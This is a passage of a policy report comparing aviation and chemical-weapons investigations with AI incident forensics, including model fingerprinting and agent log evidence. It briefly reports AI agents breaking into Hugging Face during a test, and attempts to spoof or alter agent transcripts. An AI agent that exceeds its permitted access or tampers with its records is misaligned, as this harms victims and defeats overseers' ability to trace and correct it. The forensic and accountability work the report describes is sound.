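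The board reported in October 2015 that a warhead from a Buk surface-to-air missile had destroyed the aircraft, and that the launch site was within an area of about 320 square kilometres in eastern Ukraine. It did not say who had fired the missile, but it concluded that Ukraine had had sufficient reason to close the airspace. The Ukrainian government had given the board the job of investigating, so this criticism is a good sign of the board's independence.

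Other bodies dealt with blame. A criminal investigation by the Netherlands, Australia, Belgium, Malaysia and Ukraine led to a trial in The Hague. According to Gwara Media's *Russia was found responsible for downing Malaysia Airlines MH17 flight in 2014*, the court sentenced the Russians Igor Girkin and Sergei Dubinsky and the Ukrainian Leonid Kharchenko to life imprisonment in November 2022. It also found that Russia had controlled the separatists' self-proclaimed Donetsk People's Republic since at least May 2014.

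In March 2022, the Netherlands and Australia brought a case before ICAO's Council over the Russian state's responsibility for downing MH17. They relied on Article 3 bis of the Chicago Convention, which bans the use of weapons against civil aircraft in flight and which ICAO's members added after the loss of Flight 007. Russia stopped taking part in the case in 2024. The Council voted against Russia on 12 May 2025, though ASIL, the American Society of International Law, dates the decision to 30 June. The French Foreign Ministry's *Vote du conseil de l'OACI sur la destruction de l'avion* says the Council had never gone so far in such a case. The Kyiv Independent's *International Civil Aviation Organization rules Russia responsible for downing MH17* reports that the two countries had also asked the Council to order Russia into negotiations.

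When Russia appealed to the International Court of Justice on 18 September 2025, its foreign ministry said the appeal did not imply that Russia recognized any act of the Council in the matter, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia appeals UN court ruling over MH17* (2025).

The separation had a clear benefit here. The families and the airlines learned after 15 months what had destroyed the aircraft, while the criminal verdict took more than eight years and the Council's vote almost eleven. But Russia still did not accept the findings. Meduza's *Russia appeals U.N. aviation authority ruling holding it responsible for 2014 downing* (2025) quotes Moscow's complaint about "questionable investigation results under the auspices of an interested party — the Netherlands". The Netherlands had led the safety investigation, hosted the trial and helped bring the case to ICAO. Different officials did each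 job, but they all worked for the same state, which made the complaint easy to make. Russia would have had less to object to if three different countries had done the work, though it would surely still have objected.

Kazakhstan led the inquiry into Azerbaijan Airlines Flight 8243 because the aircraft happened to crash there. On 25 December 2024 the Embraer 190 was approaching Grozny in Russia when, according to preliminary findings in Report's *Kazakhstan completes AZAL plane expert reviews, finalizing technical findings* (2026), a Russian Pantsir-S air defence system hit it. The crew flew on across the Caspian Sea and crashed near Aktau in Kazakhstan, where 38 of the 67 people on board died. If the aircraft had come down near Grozny, Russia would have had the right to lead the inquiry.

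Russia still sits on the Kazakh commission, as do Azerbaijan and the manufacturer. In the days after the crash, Russia's aviation authority spoke of a bird strike, and President Putin did not acknowledge until October 2025 that Russian missiles had exploded near the aircraft. Kazakhstan released an interim report on 29 December 2025, four days after the anniversary of the crash. The Astana Times' *AZAL Plane Crash Investigation Near Aktau Enters Final Stage* (2026) reports that Kazakhstan's deputy prime minister, Kanat Bozumbayev, said on 20 March 2026 that all the expert assessments had arrived. He expected the final conclusions within months. According to the news agency Report, Kazakh prosecutors in the criminal case were still waiting to hear from Russia.

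Russia and Azerbaijan settled before the investigators reached their final conclusions. On 15 April, less than four weeks after Bozumbayev spoke, Petrova (2026) reported in *Россия и Азербайджан договорились о компенсациях за крушение самолета AZAL* that the two foreign ministries had announced a settlement with compensation. By the end of June, a Russian deputy foreign minister was describing the matter as closed. Vesti.UZ's *Москва и Баку закрыли тему крушения самолёта AZAL* (2026) gives the cause as an accidental firing of air defences. The settlement gives the victims' families money sooner than a court would have. It also puts the technical investigators in an awkward position, because finding a different cause would embarrass two of the governments on their commission.

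In all four cases, explaining the cause without implying blame was harder than it is after an engine fire. Naming a missile's type and launch area points to whoever operated it, so a suspected government has reason to obstruct even an inquiry set up not to assign blame.

### The diverted Ryanair flight

ICAO has also assigned responsibility directly, outside Annex 13. On 23 May 2021 a Belarusian air traffic controller told the crew of Ryanair Flight FR4978, flying from Athens to Vilnius, about a bomb threat. There was no bomb, but the aircraft landed in Minsk, where the authorities arrested Roman Protasevich, an opposition journalist, and his companion, Sofia Sapega. ICAO's Council asked the Secretariat to find out what had happened. According to ICAO's *Fact Finding Investigation Report*, the Secretariat formed a team of its own experts in aviation security, aircraft operations, air navigation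 and air law. The team relied solely on information that states supplied.

By January 2022 the team had concluded that the threat was deliberately false but had not established who was behind it. AINonline's *ICAO Report on Ryanair Diversion to Minsk Is Missing Key Facts* (2022) reports that the team could not finish without information from Belarus. Officials there had refused access to the controller, records of the controller's calls and footage from well-placed airport cameras, according to bne IntelliNews' *The UN's civil aviation agency ICAO is not convinced*. They had also failed to preserve records, even though criminal investigators in Belarus were already working on the case, and had not explained this satisfactorily.

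The email containing the threat was the weak point in the Belarusian account. Belarus claimed to have received it about half an hour before the diversion, but provided only a screenshot, without the email itself or the server logs. The team got data from an email provider registered in Switzerland showing that the message was sent after the aircraft had begun its descent towards Minsk, so that email could not have been the reason for the warning to the crew.

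The missing witness, Oleg Golegov, was the controller who had handled the flight. He fled Belarus with his family in July 2021 and later claimed that the Belarusian KGB had organised the diversion, according to Meduza's *UN aviation agency releases fact-finding report on Ryanair incident in Belarus* (2022). The team then interviewed him and obtained his audio recordings. In July 2022, over a strong objection from Russia's representative, the Council concluded that senior Belarusian officials had ordered the false threat to be communicated, as ICAO (2022) announced. It condemned Belarus for unlawful interference, reported the breaches to ICAO's Assembly and asked its President to send the findings to the UN Secretary-General.

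Golegov told his story after he was beyond the reach of the government he accused, and that distance probably did more than confidentiality to make him willing to speak. For an AI company's engineer in an authoritarian state, a way out of the country may similarly do more to encourage testimony than any rule about sealed transcripts.

Belarus rejected the findings in its *Position with regard to the report of the fact-finding investigation team* (2022), which it sent to the UN that October, saying it "categorically disagrees" with the conclusions. In Radio Belarus' *Belarus resolutely disagrees with findings of ICAO report on Ryanair incident*, a Belarusian diplomat complained that the report contained no interviews with the pilots, asked why they had destroyed the cockpit audio, and accused several countries of refusing to supply information. His criticism of the method was fair, because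 a team that relies on what governments choose to send will have gaps. But Belarus had created some of the worst gaps itself, and the Swiss data and the controller's recordings did not depend on its cooperation.

### Which AI incidents suit a no-blame inquiry

The best candidates for no-blame investigation are failures in testing or deployment, where nobody intended the harm and the developer's staff know things that logs don't record. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, an outside investigator would have wanted to know who configured the test, what warnings the staff saw and why nobody stopped the agents sooner. Engineers can answer such questions, but their lawyers will advise them not to if the answers could be used in court. Confidential interviews could therefore be valuable, even if the evidence for them from aviation is weaker than its reputation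 suggests.

Investigators have less reason to withhold logs from prosecutors than to withhold interviews, because an engineer may be more candid in private, but a log records the same events whoever reads it. The annex similarly protects cockpit conversations more than engine readings. If prosecutors could obtain logs, companies might record less. Aviation rules prevent this by requiring airliners to carry recorders, but no worldwide rule yet requires AI developers to keep comparable logs.

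Aviation's rules on participation would transfer well to AI incidents. A developer's engineers could advise the investigation but not run it, under the supervision of their government's representative, as a manufacturer's engineers do after a crash. Every state involved could comment on a draft report and have its technical objections printed with the final version.

Choosing the lead state would be harder. An aircraft comes down in one place, while a malfunctioning AI agent could damage computers in 20 countries within an hour. The annex's rule for accidents outside any state's territory puts the state of registry in charge. The nearest equivalent for AI is the developer's home state, which may also have the most to hide. The country that suffered the most damage has a better claim, but it would face the complaint that Russia made about the Netherlands. A country with neither the developer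 nor many victims would be the best choice, if it has or can borrow enough expertise.

A no-blame inquiry does not suit deliberate misuse, because investigators who are looking for a culprit should not promise to keep evidence out of court. Safety investigators could still examine why the developer's safeguards failed, much as the Dutch Safety Board examined why Ukraine had left its airspace open to airliners.

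A suspected state should not investigate itself and expect others to believe its findings. If a government's military AI system malfunctioned and struck a neighbouring country, the government could follow Annex 13's procedure and still produce a report like Iran's that focuses on a technical error and omits who deployed the system and under what orders. The neighbour would need an outside team with permission to name those responsible. That team should also look for evidence in third countries, as ICAO did with the Swiss email provider.

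Investigators who don't yet know whether they are dealing with misuse or failure could adopt the annex's rule and alert the security authorities as soon as they suspect a deliberate act. But if they then give confidential witness statements to people who are building a case, they break their promise to the witnesses, and the next engineer will stay silent. It would be safer to copy the logs and the model first, since no such promise covers them, and to hold confidential interviews only once an attack looks unlikely. However, memories fade and colleagues compare their stories in the meantime, which is an argument for having two separate teams from the first day.

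## Gathering evidence when the suspected state refuses access

The OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team (IIT) started work in June 2019, but it could not visit the attack sites because the Syrian government kept it out of the country. By the time that government fell in December 2024, the team had published four of its five reports. It relied on interviews, objects that other people had collected, records of aircraft movements, and samples of Syria's chemicals that the OPCW already had.

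### Choosing the attacks

By June 2019 the OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission (FFM) had identified 39 incidents in which chemical weapons were used or probably used. The UN–OPCW Joint Investigative Mechanism (JIM) had already named those responsible for six, which left 33. The IIT ranked these by the number of casualties, the amount and reliability of the FFM's evidence, and the chemical involved. It also considered whether attacks formed a pattern and how hard it would be to find out more. OPCW's *Work of the Investigation and Identification Team* (2019) lists the nine incidents the team prioritised. The team began with three attacks on Ltamenah, a village about 24 kilometres from Hama, because they happened within a week of one another and the June 2018 decision specifically mentioned them.

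This ranking suits a small team, but it favours attacks that left good evidence, so the IIT's reports can't be used to estimate what share of the chemical attacks each side carried out. An AI body that chose cases in the same way would mostly investigate developers that keep detailed logs, and rarely those that record little. It would need to take some cases because of the harm done, even when the records are poor.

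The OPCW also published the nationalities of the people in the team or supporting it. They came from 13 countries, none of which was Syria or a permanent member of the Security Council. That partly answered the complaint that Syria's accusers were running the investigation, though six of the 13 countries belonged to NATO.

### Asking without the power to compel

The IIT cannot compel anyone to give evidence, so it writes to governments asking them to cooperate. According to the OPCW, 16 states gave the team information or other help for the Ltamenah investigation. Syria and some other OPCW members refused to recognise the team.

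The IIT offered to meet Syrian officials wherever they liked, and asked about the criminal investigations that the convention required Syria to carry out. In December 2019 it asked for evidence to support Syria's claim that opposition groups had staged attacks. Syria did not take up these offers or supply the evidence. The IIT therefore tested the version of events that Syrian diplomats had given to the OPCW and the UN.

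The team decided not to treat Syria's silence as evidence of guilt. It also had reliable indications that people who knew about chemical attacks faced threats, but it drew no conclusion about the perpetrators from those threats. The drawback of this restraint is that a government can benefit from withholding evidence without the refusal counting against it in the findings. But a finding based partly on silence would be easier to attack. The argument for restraint is stronger with AI, since a developer may withhold its logs only because its government forbids sharing them.

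Information from other governments is also hard to assess when readers cannot tell whether it came from a government that had already accused Syria. The first report attributes some important claims only to "States Parties" or "multiple sources", including the claim that former members of Syria's chemical weapons unit were at Shayrat airbase in late March 2017.

The IIT interviewed 20 people about Ltamenah and also used earlier witness statements. It used information only with informed consent. In a later case, it also avoided contacting potential witnesses if doing so might endanger them. It checked what people said against other accounts and physical evidence. For example, one witness drew a helicopter's path from memory, and others confirmed it.

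Some of the most useful witnesses were spotters, people in opposition areas who watched aircraft and listened to pilots' radio traffic to warn others to take shelter. They were hardly neutral, since they lived under the bombing, but they had been tracking flights for their own safety before anyone planned to use the information against a government. In an AI case, network providers and cloud hosts outside the suspected state might similarly have useful records kept for other reasons.

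### Following a fragment from the crater to the laboratory

Chain of custody is the record of who held a piece of evidence, when, and what they did to it. When OPCW inspectors collect a sample themselves, they can seal it and send it to an OPCW-approved laboratory. At Ltamenah, other people collected the evidence, and the FFM often received it months later. The IIT had to reconstruct what had happened to it in the meantime.

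One fragment, a heavy metal cone, reached the FFM on 19 February 2018, nearly 11 months after the attack of 24 March 2017. The IIT traced it using OPCW documents and videos from the time. A specialised institute confirmed where the videos were filmed, and the IIT asked witnesses about them and about the cone's collection and handover. Two approved laboratories analysed the cone, which carried traces of sarin. A sample from the crater, which the FFM had received but never analysed, also carried traces of sarin.

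The team set aside a second fragment, a corroded metal sheet, because it could not fully confirm the chain of custody and some measurements did not fit a Syrian chemical bomb. Dropping weak evidence for the expected conclusion is a good sign of discipline.

A reconstructed chain of custody can show that the object in the laboratory is the one in the video, but not that nobody tampered with it in the meantime. The IIT therefore also looked for traces in places that would have been hard to contaminate.

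### From a bomb crater to an air force brigade

The attacks of 24 and 30 March 2017 left craters in southern Ltamenah. Munitions specialists linked fragments from both sites to the M4000, a 350-kilogram bomb that only Syria is known to have built. Its front compartment holds methylphosphonyl difluoride (DF), and its rear one holds isopropanol and hexamine. Before the ground crew load the bomb onto an aircraft, a paddle pierces the membrane between the compartments and mixes the contents to make sarin.

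The cone's inner wall was the wrong thickness for the MYM6000, Syria's other chemical bomb. At the second site, people had also recovered a tail fin, part of the mixing paddle and two filling plugs. An M4000 that Syria had converted to carry ordinary explosives would have burst into smaller and sharper pieces.

Both plugs were intact and hard to open, and the laboratory found traces of sarin production inside them. Someone faking an attack would have found it much harder to get chemicals inside a closed plug than to pour them over scrap metal. The fuze had also worked normally on impact, which made it less likely that someone had blown up an empty bomb on the ground.

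The chemistry provided a second link to Syria. Sarin contains by-products that depend on the ingredients and the production process, and the OPCW had samples of DF from Syria's stockpile to compare. The IIT's tests went as follows:

1. Three approved laboratories analysed five of the DF samples, using several techniques.
2. One laboratory carried out distillation experiments on the samples.
3. One laboratory made sarin from two samples with different compositions, and from DF of its own.
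4. The IIT compared the resulting chemicals with those in samples from Ltamenah and from the attack on Khan Sheikhoun in April 2017.

The chemicals from these experiments correlated strongly with those from the attacks, and the IIT knew of no other state or group that had made sarin in this way. This is good evidence of origin, but it depends partly on there being no known alternative. The detailed analysis is in a confidential annex. OPCW member states, including Russia, can read it under certain conditions and have their chemists check the work, but independent scientists and the rest of the public cannot.

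The comparison was possible only because the OPCW already had material from the suspect. AI investigators would similarly need to obtain authentic copies of models before an incident. If they had to ask for a copy afterwards, the suspect could choose what to give them.

Flight information connected the bombs to a unit. On 24 March, a Syrian Su-22 jet took off from Shayrat between 5:30 and 5:45 and attacked Ltamenah. For 30 March the IIT had more precise times from several sources. A Su-22 left the base at 5:36, was flying north at about 5:50 and was back by 6:03. The round trip is about 190 kilometres, so its average speed was:

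190 km ÷ 27 minutes ≈ 420 km/h

That is an ordinary speed for a jet. Since the return leg is about 95 kilometres, the bomb must have fallen a few minutes before 6:00, which fits the approximate time witnesses gave.

Russian aircraft also flew over the area every day in March 2017, but Russia had retired its version of the Su-22 by 1998. Only the Syrian air force used the type in that part of the war. Two squadrons flew it from Shayrat, and both belonged to the 50th Brigade of the 22nd Air Division. The IIT could therefore name the brigade without knowing who the pilot was.

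Each kind of evidence, taken alone, has an innocent explanation. Rebels might have captured a bomb or obtained some sarin, and a jet might have dropped ordinary explosives. The IIT looked into theft and found no information that any M4000 bombs had gone missing. Syria itself insisted that it had always controlled its stockpile and had destroyed or used these bombs by November 2013.

It also considered whether rebels could have scavenged contaminated fragments from a site where Syria had tested sarin in or before 2009. They would have had to store the fragments for years and plant them just as a Syrian jet flew over. The attack of 24 March also received almost no publicity, and the FFM first heard of it while investigating Khan Sheikhoun. This is the best argument against staging at Ltamenah, since rebels who faked an attack for propaganda would have publicized it.

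The evidence was weaker above brigade level. The IIT stated that attacks of this kind happen only on orders from the highest levels of the armed forces, but it could not establish who had given the orders.

The team also had less evidence for the attack of 25 March, when a chlorine cylinder came through the roof of Ltamenah's hospital, a reinforced cave. Chlorine is a common industrial chemical, and no by-product reveals where it came from. The team could not get the cylinder out of Syria, so it worked from pictures. A forensic institute estimated that the cylinder was 38 centimetres wide and the hole in the roof at least 50. A medical expert would not conclude with high confidence that chlorine had caused the symptoms.

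The case against the air force therefore relied heavily on witnesses, spotters and intercepted communications, which described a helicopter from Hama airbase. The IIT also received information that the Tiger Forces, an elite army unit, took part, but left this out of its findings because the information was uncorroborated.

### The five reports

The IIT has used the same basic method in all its reports:

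| Report | Attack | Agent | Named perpetrator | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Ltamenah, 24, 25 and 30 March 2017 | Sarin on 24 and 30 March, chlorine on 25 March | Syrian air force | 8 April 2020 |
| Second | Saraqib, 4 February 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian air force, under the control of the Tiger Forces | 12 April 2021 |
| Third | Douma, 7 April 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian air force, under the control of the Tiger Forces | 27 January 2023 |
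| Fourth | Marea, 1 September 2015 | Sulfur mustard | ISIL (Islamic State) | 22 February 2024 |
| Fifth | Kafr Zeita, 1 October 2016 | Chlorine | Syrian air force, under the control of the Tiger Forces | 21 January 2026 |

The finding against ISIL is some evidence that the IIT was not just looking for ways to blame the Syrian government. But it isn't a hard test of impartiality, because no government was likely to defend ISIL. A finding against a rebel group with powerful foreign backers would have been stronger evidence.

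### Testing for a staged attack at Kafr Zeita

The first nine cases included an attack on Kafr Zeita in April 2014 but not the attack there on 1 October 2016, because the FFM did not report on it until January 2022. The IIT opened its investigation in March 2024, more than seven years after the attack. According to the OPCW, the team reviewed over 15,600 files totalling 980 gigabytes, along with 53 witness statements and data from 13 samples. The team took 12 of those samples itself in October 2024, from the cylinder the OPCW had been storing.

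The IIT also engaged nine outside specialists from three regions of the world, none of whom had worked on the incident before. Two toxicologists assessed the symptoms from anonymised accounts by 28 people, so that names could not influence them. A ballistics expert and a trajectory expert gave separate advice. New experts are more likely to notice an earlier mistake, but these experts still depended on evidence that the OPCW had gathered.

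The IIT considered two ways in which someone might have staged the attack. One was to bring in an empty commercial cylinder and damage it to look like a weapon. To test this, the team checked whether chlorine had escaped from the cylinder and in what direction:

- Rust from the cylinder's neck contained 1.4 and 1.9 milligrams of chloride per gram, against 0.2 and 0.3 on the body.
- Paint at the base of the neck contained 21 times as much of a fatty acid that forms on contact with reactive chlorine as paint further down.
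- The broken brass valve had turned red-brown because it had lost zinc from its surface. In a laboratory, chlorine gas produced a similar colour within 30 minutes. Bleach turned brass black-green, and hydrochloric acid caused only slight browning in 24 hours.

These results are consistent with gas rushing out of the top of a full cylinder. A forger would have needed skilled chemists and several chemicals to reproduce the pattern, and the IIT found no evidence of such an operation.

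Someone might also have moved a cylinder there from an earlier chlorine attack, in which case the chemical pattern would be genuine. The IIT "confidently" ruled out this kind of staging based on the colour of the valve. The valve was still bright red-brown in photographs from about 15 hours after the attack, while a similar valve from Saraqib had visibly changed within 14 days. The team knew of no other cylinder attack near Kafr Zeita recent enough to explain the colour.

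The comparison uses one valve, photographed on two dates two weeks apart, so it doesn't show how quickly the colour fades. It also depends on the assumption that someone would have reported any earlier attack nearby. The chemistry makes it unlikely that the cylinder was moved, but the case against staging is stronger when the ballistics are included.

The ballistics expert calculated that the cylinder struck the ground at about 120 metres per second, within 20 degrees of a right angle to the slope. The trajectory expert then ran more than 40,000 simulations. A helicopter could have caused the damage by dropping the cylinder from above 800 metres if it was flying slowly, or from above 550 metres if it was flying fast. The simulations assumed a steel frame, parts of which appear in photographs. The expert also concluded that the damage required a nose cap, whose presence the IIT inferred from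 a dent in the cylinder.

A plane could have produced the same impact by flying slowly at no more than 150 metres, but the IIT considered this highly implausible. Twenty-two witnesses described a helicopter.

Identifying the helicopter was harder. The IIT mapped 13 airbases within range of a Mi-8/17, the type it believed had dropped the cylinder. Opposition forces held six of the bases, and the team had no evidence that those forces flew crewed aircraft. It considered another base too close to the front line, and satellite images showed no Mi-8/17s at two more. It chose Hama from the remaining four because of witness statements, including those of at least five spotters on duty that day, and advice from former pilots and military experts.

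The new Syrian authorities gave the IIT its best opportunity to check this. In February 2025 a member of the IIT entered Syria for the first time, and that September officials handed over documents, including flight records for Hama on the day of the attack. The records do not show a Mi-8/17 taking off at the right time. Experts told the IIT that leaving a chemical mission out of official records would fit the Syrian military's usual secrecy.

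The explanation is plausible, but it makes the finding hard to disprove. If the records had shown a flight, they would have confirmed the finding, and when they didn't, the experts attributed the gap to secrecy. The IIT also attributed gaps in other flight data to a spotter network that was new and not fully working, yet it relied on the memories of people in that network to identify the base. It did openly report the records that didn't show the flight, and it did not rely on an alleged recording of the pilot because it could not verify the recording.

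Russia also flew Mi-8/17 helicopters in Syria. The type of jet was enough to exclude Russia at Ltamenah, but at Kafr Zeita the IIT had only witnesses, other sources and a lack of evidence that anyone other than Syria had operated the helicopter. The evidence that a helicopter dropped the cylinder is therefore stronger than the evidence that the helicopter was Syrian. The IIT uses the same label, "reasonable grounds", for both findings, so readers have to go through the details to see the difference.

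Security and logistical problems kept the team from visiting Kafr Zeita before it finished its work, and the team expected to find little there after so long. Even full access may yield little evidence if it comes too late.

In a correction on 31 March 2026, the OPCW added a note to the report about the cylinder's markings, which included the chemical symbol for chlorine and the brand name of NORINCO, a Chinese arms company. The note said that the markings were reported only as a description and did not indicate the cylinder's origin or contents, because industrial gas cylinders have multiple uses. Without the note, a reader could easily have taken the brand name as a hint that China had supplied the weapon.

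The original report cited the markings to support its finding that the cylinder held chlorine, and the correction left that sentence unchanged. The finding does not depend on the markings, because two laboratories found a high concentration of chloride inside the cylinder. Investigators who publish the name of an AI model should include a similar warning from the start, because the name identifies the model's developer, not the person who used it.

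### The weapons found in 2026

In May 2026, OPCW inspectors found weapons that Assad's government had hidden from them. Their monthly report, dated 26 May (Arab News, *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*, 2026), described dozens of undeclared chemical munitions "such as aerial bombs and rockets" at several sites (AP, 2026). Inspectors also found thousands of pages of documents and, separately, chemicals that they were still analysing (Digi24, *Arsenalul interzis al lui Bashar al-Assad*).

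Others compared the munitions to weapons used in attacks. Mohamad Katoub, Syria's representative to the OPCW, told Reuters that they were similar to those used in deadly gas attacks, according to JNS's *Dozens more Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria*. He speaks for the government that overthrew Assad and has arrested 18 suspects, so he has a stake in the comparison. A UN News article, which Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) republished on 4 June, describes some of the rockets as the type used at Ghouta in 2013. The IIT never investigated Ghouta, and its findings against the air force did not involve rockets.

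The discovery confirms that Assad's government kept chemical munitions after promising to give them all up. It also weakens Syria's claim that it had no M4000 bombs left by the time of the Ltamenah attacks. But the public accounts don't include the model of the aerial bombs, so they don't confirm that these were M4000s. They are even weaker evidence about the chlorine attacks, which used industrial cylinders.

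A bomb found in storage also can't show who flew a particular aircraft in 2017 or who gave the order. The discovery even weakens one piece of evidence the IIT had cited, Syria's assurance that its stockpile was always under its control, because Syria's declaration has now proved false. The team's own search for evidence of theft still counts, as do the flights and the lack of publicity.

The documents could be a better test of the IIT's findings than the weapons. UN News' *Syria* reports that the new government told the Security Council in June that it had handed over more than 60,000 pages and assisted 32 visits by OPCW inspectors. If the pages include orders, loading records or fuller flight logs, they might confirm who carried out an attack or show that the IIT made a mistake.

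The discovery did not persuade Russia. Its delegate questioned how quickly the OPCW seemed to be assigning blame for the newly found substances and said the organisation had "long ago compromised itself". The OPCW was in effect checking its own work, although using different evidence. Inviting specialists from sceptical states to examine the bombs would have weakened that objection.

Later OPCW statements have dealt mostly with destroying the weapons. Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) reports that by September the organisation had confirmed the destruction of at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such work since 2014. In November, according to Ibrahim's *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (2026), the Syrian state news agency reported that the OPCW's Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, had praised Syria's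 cooperation. Neither account adds evidence about who carried out the attacks. Destroying the bombs makes Syria safer, but any future comparison with the Ltamenah fragments will depend on the samples and measurements that inspectors took beforehand.

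## Linking an AI incident to a particular model and account

In Syria, investigators used fragments from a crater to identify the air force that had dropped the bomb. After an AI incident, investigators would mostly follow records from the victim's computers to the agent that did the damage, then to the model behind the agent and the account that was using it. Tests for identifying models have improved since 2025, but one model can have millions of users, so investigators need the account to trace the incident to a person.

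### Who holds the evidence

No single party can trace an AI incident from the harm to the account behind it. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Owns This Agent?* that a victim can see what an agent did but not whose account was behind it. The company hosting the model has the account information but can't tell which of its many sessions caused the harm. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, nobody linked the attack to OpenAI until the two companies connected the findings of their separate inquiries.

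| Evidence | Who holds it | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network requests, and commands run on the attacked machines | Victim | What the agent did, and when | Which model and account were behind it |
| Server rental, traffic and payment records | Cloud host | Which customer rented the machine the agent worked from | Whether the customer gave a real name |
| Account and session logs | Developer, or another company hosting the model | What went into the model and came out, when, and on which account | What happened outside the model, and who was using the account |
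| The agent's transcript and settings | Operator | The instructions, the agent's reasoning and the tools it used | Whether anyone has edited the files |
| The exact model version | Developer, or anyone if the weights are public | How the model tends to behave | What it did on the day |

The operator's machine often has the fullest record. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) examines OpenClaw, an agent that people install on their own computers, and finds nearly all of its data in one hidden folder. The session transcripts there are the richest source because they contain the agent's reasoning and tool use as well as its messages. A hostile government is unlikely to hand over such a folder, but an attacker may expose records by accident. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) describes a campaign in which this happened with session logs and configuration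 files. The security company Palo Alto Networks used them to identify the DeepSeek model and the agent software.

Whoever controls a machine can edit its transcripts. According to *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), the independent investigation of the Hugging Face attack found attempts to spoof or alter them. The paper proposes storing a hash of each record somewhere the company can't alter it. A hash is a short code that no longer matches if anyone changes the record. This would expose later edits, but not a record that was already false when the company made the hash.

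Some evidence lasts only moments. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) gives as examples the text assembled for the model at each step and the contents of the chips' memory, which companies rarely save. It recommends collecting the most short-lived evidence first. *FALC* (2026), a catalogue of the traces AI systems leave, adds two more examples, cached data and reasoning that the system never shows its user.

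Logs last longer, but some customers use services that keep none. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep complete logs for an initial period, retain them longer if an investigation requires it, and restrict who can opt out of storage. The OPCW was able to open its Kafr Zeita investigation years after the attack. An AI body should begin by asking every company involved to preserve its logs, because they might be gone within a few months.

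### Fingerprints from a model's outputs

A model fingerprint is a pattern in a model's outputs or parameters that investigators can use to recognise it. *AdaptPrint* (2026) distinguishes fingerprints, which come from a model's own characteristics, from watermarks, which somebody adds on purpose. Fingerprints can therefore work on models whose developers never prepared for an investigation.

If a suspect model is still answering questions, investigators can compare it with a known one. Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, do this by looking for shared mistakes, much as historians infer that two manuscripts with the same unusual error have a common ancestor:

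1. They put 3,000 multiple-choice questions to the known model, changing the order of the options each time.
2. They keep questions on which it confidently and consistently picks the same wrong answer, and an unrelated model rarely does.
3. They select the best 40 as the fingerprint.
4. They put those 40 to the suspect model, again in every order, and count how often it makes the same choice.

In one example, a descendant of the known model matched it on 39 of the 40 questions, while an unrelated model matched it on 10. Across 770 pairs of models, Stemma detected 87.8% of the related pairs at a threshold that wrongly matched 1% of the unrelated ones. Four rival methods detected 7% to 19% of the related pairs at the same false-alarm rate.

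The gap is partly due to the format of the questions. When Zhang and colleagues gave every model the questions in the same raw format, Stemma detected 89.8% and the best rival 81.6%. The false-alarm rate is based on few cases, since 1% of the 672 unrelated pairs is only six or seven. The models had at most 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest commercial models. Investigators also need the known model's internal probabilities for each answer to build the fingerprint, and for a closed model they may have to ask its developer for them.

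Other tests of this kind give weaker results. *SetPrint* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026) adds small typing errors to questions and compares how the two models' answers change. On LeaFBench, a public collection of related and unrelated models, it detected 40.3% of derived models at a 1% false alarm rate. The other output-only methods detected between 25% and 37%.

ZeroPrint, one of those methods, had a detection rate of 36.6% on LeaFBench but 19.4% on the models that Zhang and colleagues chose for Stemma. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), which introduced ZeroPrint, acknowledges that output-only methods are less reliable because outputs vary from one run to the next. Because error rates depend this much on the test, an investigator who cites one should have measured it on models and under conditions like those in the case.

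### Recognising an attacker from the victim's records

After an attack, investigators often can't query the model and can only study what the agent did on the victim's systems. Pasquini and colleagues designed decoy services to make those actions more useful for identifying the model. One decoy offers passwords and keys but requires the agent to write a short record of the change it wants to make. Models word such records differently, so a program compares the text with samples from known models.

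The decoys can also reveal the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. Some harnesses mask passwords before passing them to the model. If the agent later tries to log in with the masked version, the defender learns how the harness handled the original. The decoy can also delay its response to a request to measure how long the harness waits before timing out.

With 15 candidate models, the method identified the right one 90% to 92% of the time on two decoys. It identified the right harness out of four in 92% of runs. An earlier study cited by Pasquini and colleagues used the commands agents typed to identify the right model family in 98% of sessions, but it tested only seven families in one scenario.

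These figures assume that the attacker's model is on the list. The program that analyses the writing chooses the closest match on the list, so if a government used a secret model of its own, the program would identify somebody else's model. Investigators need a test that can return "none of these". The victim must also have installed the decoys before the attack.

### Fingerprints in the parameters

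Investigators who obtain the suspect model itself can examine its parameters. Zhang, Xu and Zheng (2025), in *SELF*, use two tables of numbers, here called Q and K, that help a language model decide which earlier words matter to the current one. A thief can scramble these tables without changing the model's answers, by reordering rows (P) and multiplying by another table and its inverse (C and C⁻¹). SELF relies on a product that survives the scrambling:

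X = QKᵀ

After scrambling, Q becomes PQC and K becomes PK(C⁻¹)ᵀ, so the product is:

(PQC)(PK(C⁻¹)ᵀ)ᵀ = PQCC⁻¹KᵀPᵀ = PXPᵀ

The two Cs cancel and P only changes the order, so the singular values of X stay the same. These values measure how strongly X stretches space in different directions. SELF combines them with similar values from a second product, calculated for the model's first eight layers, into a fingerprint. Two models count as a match if the distance between their fingerprints is below 24.

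In the tests on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 2, related models were between almost zero and about 21 apart, and unrelated models were at least 34 apart. A heavily cut-down version of Llama 2 came close to the limit, at 23.3. Han and colleagues report that REEF, another method that examines a model's internals, detected 63.4% of derived models on LeaFBench at a 1% false-alarm rate, while SetPrint detected 40.3%.

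The higher accuracy requires access to both models' parameters. That is easy with open-weight models and possible if police seize a machine. Investigators could not get the parameters of a closed model on servers in an uncooperative country, so they would have only the weaker tests for the hardest cases.

### How much a match proves

Even an excellent test can mislead when there are many candidates. Suppose a fingerprint test detects the true source 99% of the time and wrongly matches an unrelated model 1% of the time. Investigators apply it to 200 models, all equally likely, of which exactly one is the source. The expected numbers of matches are:

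True matches: 1 × 0.99 = 0.99

False matches: 199 × 0.01 = 1.99

Chance that a given match is right: 0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 1.99) ≈ 33%

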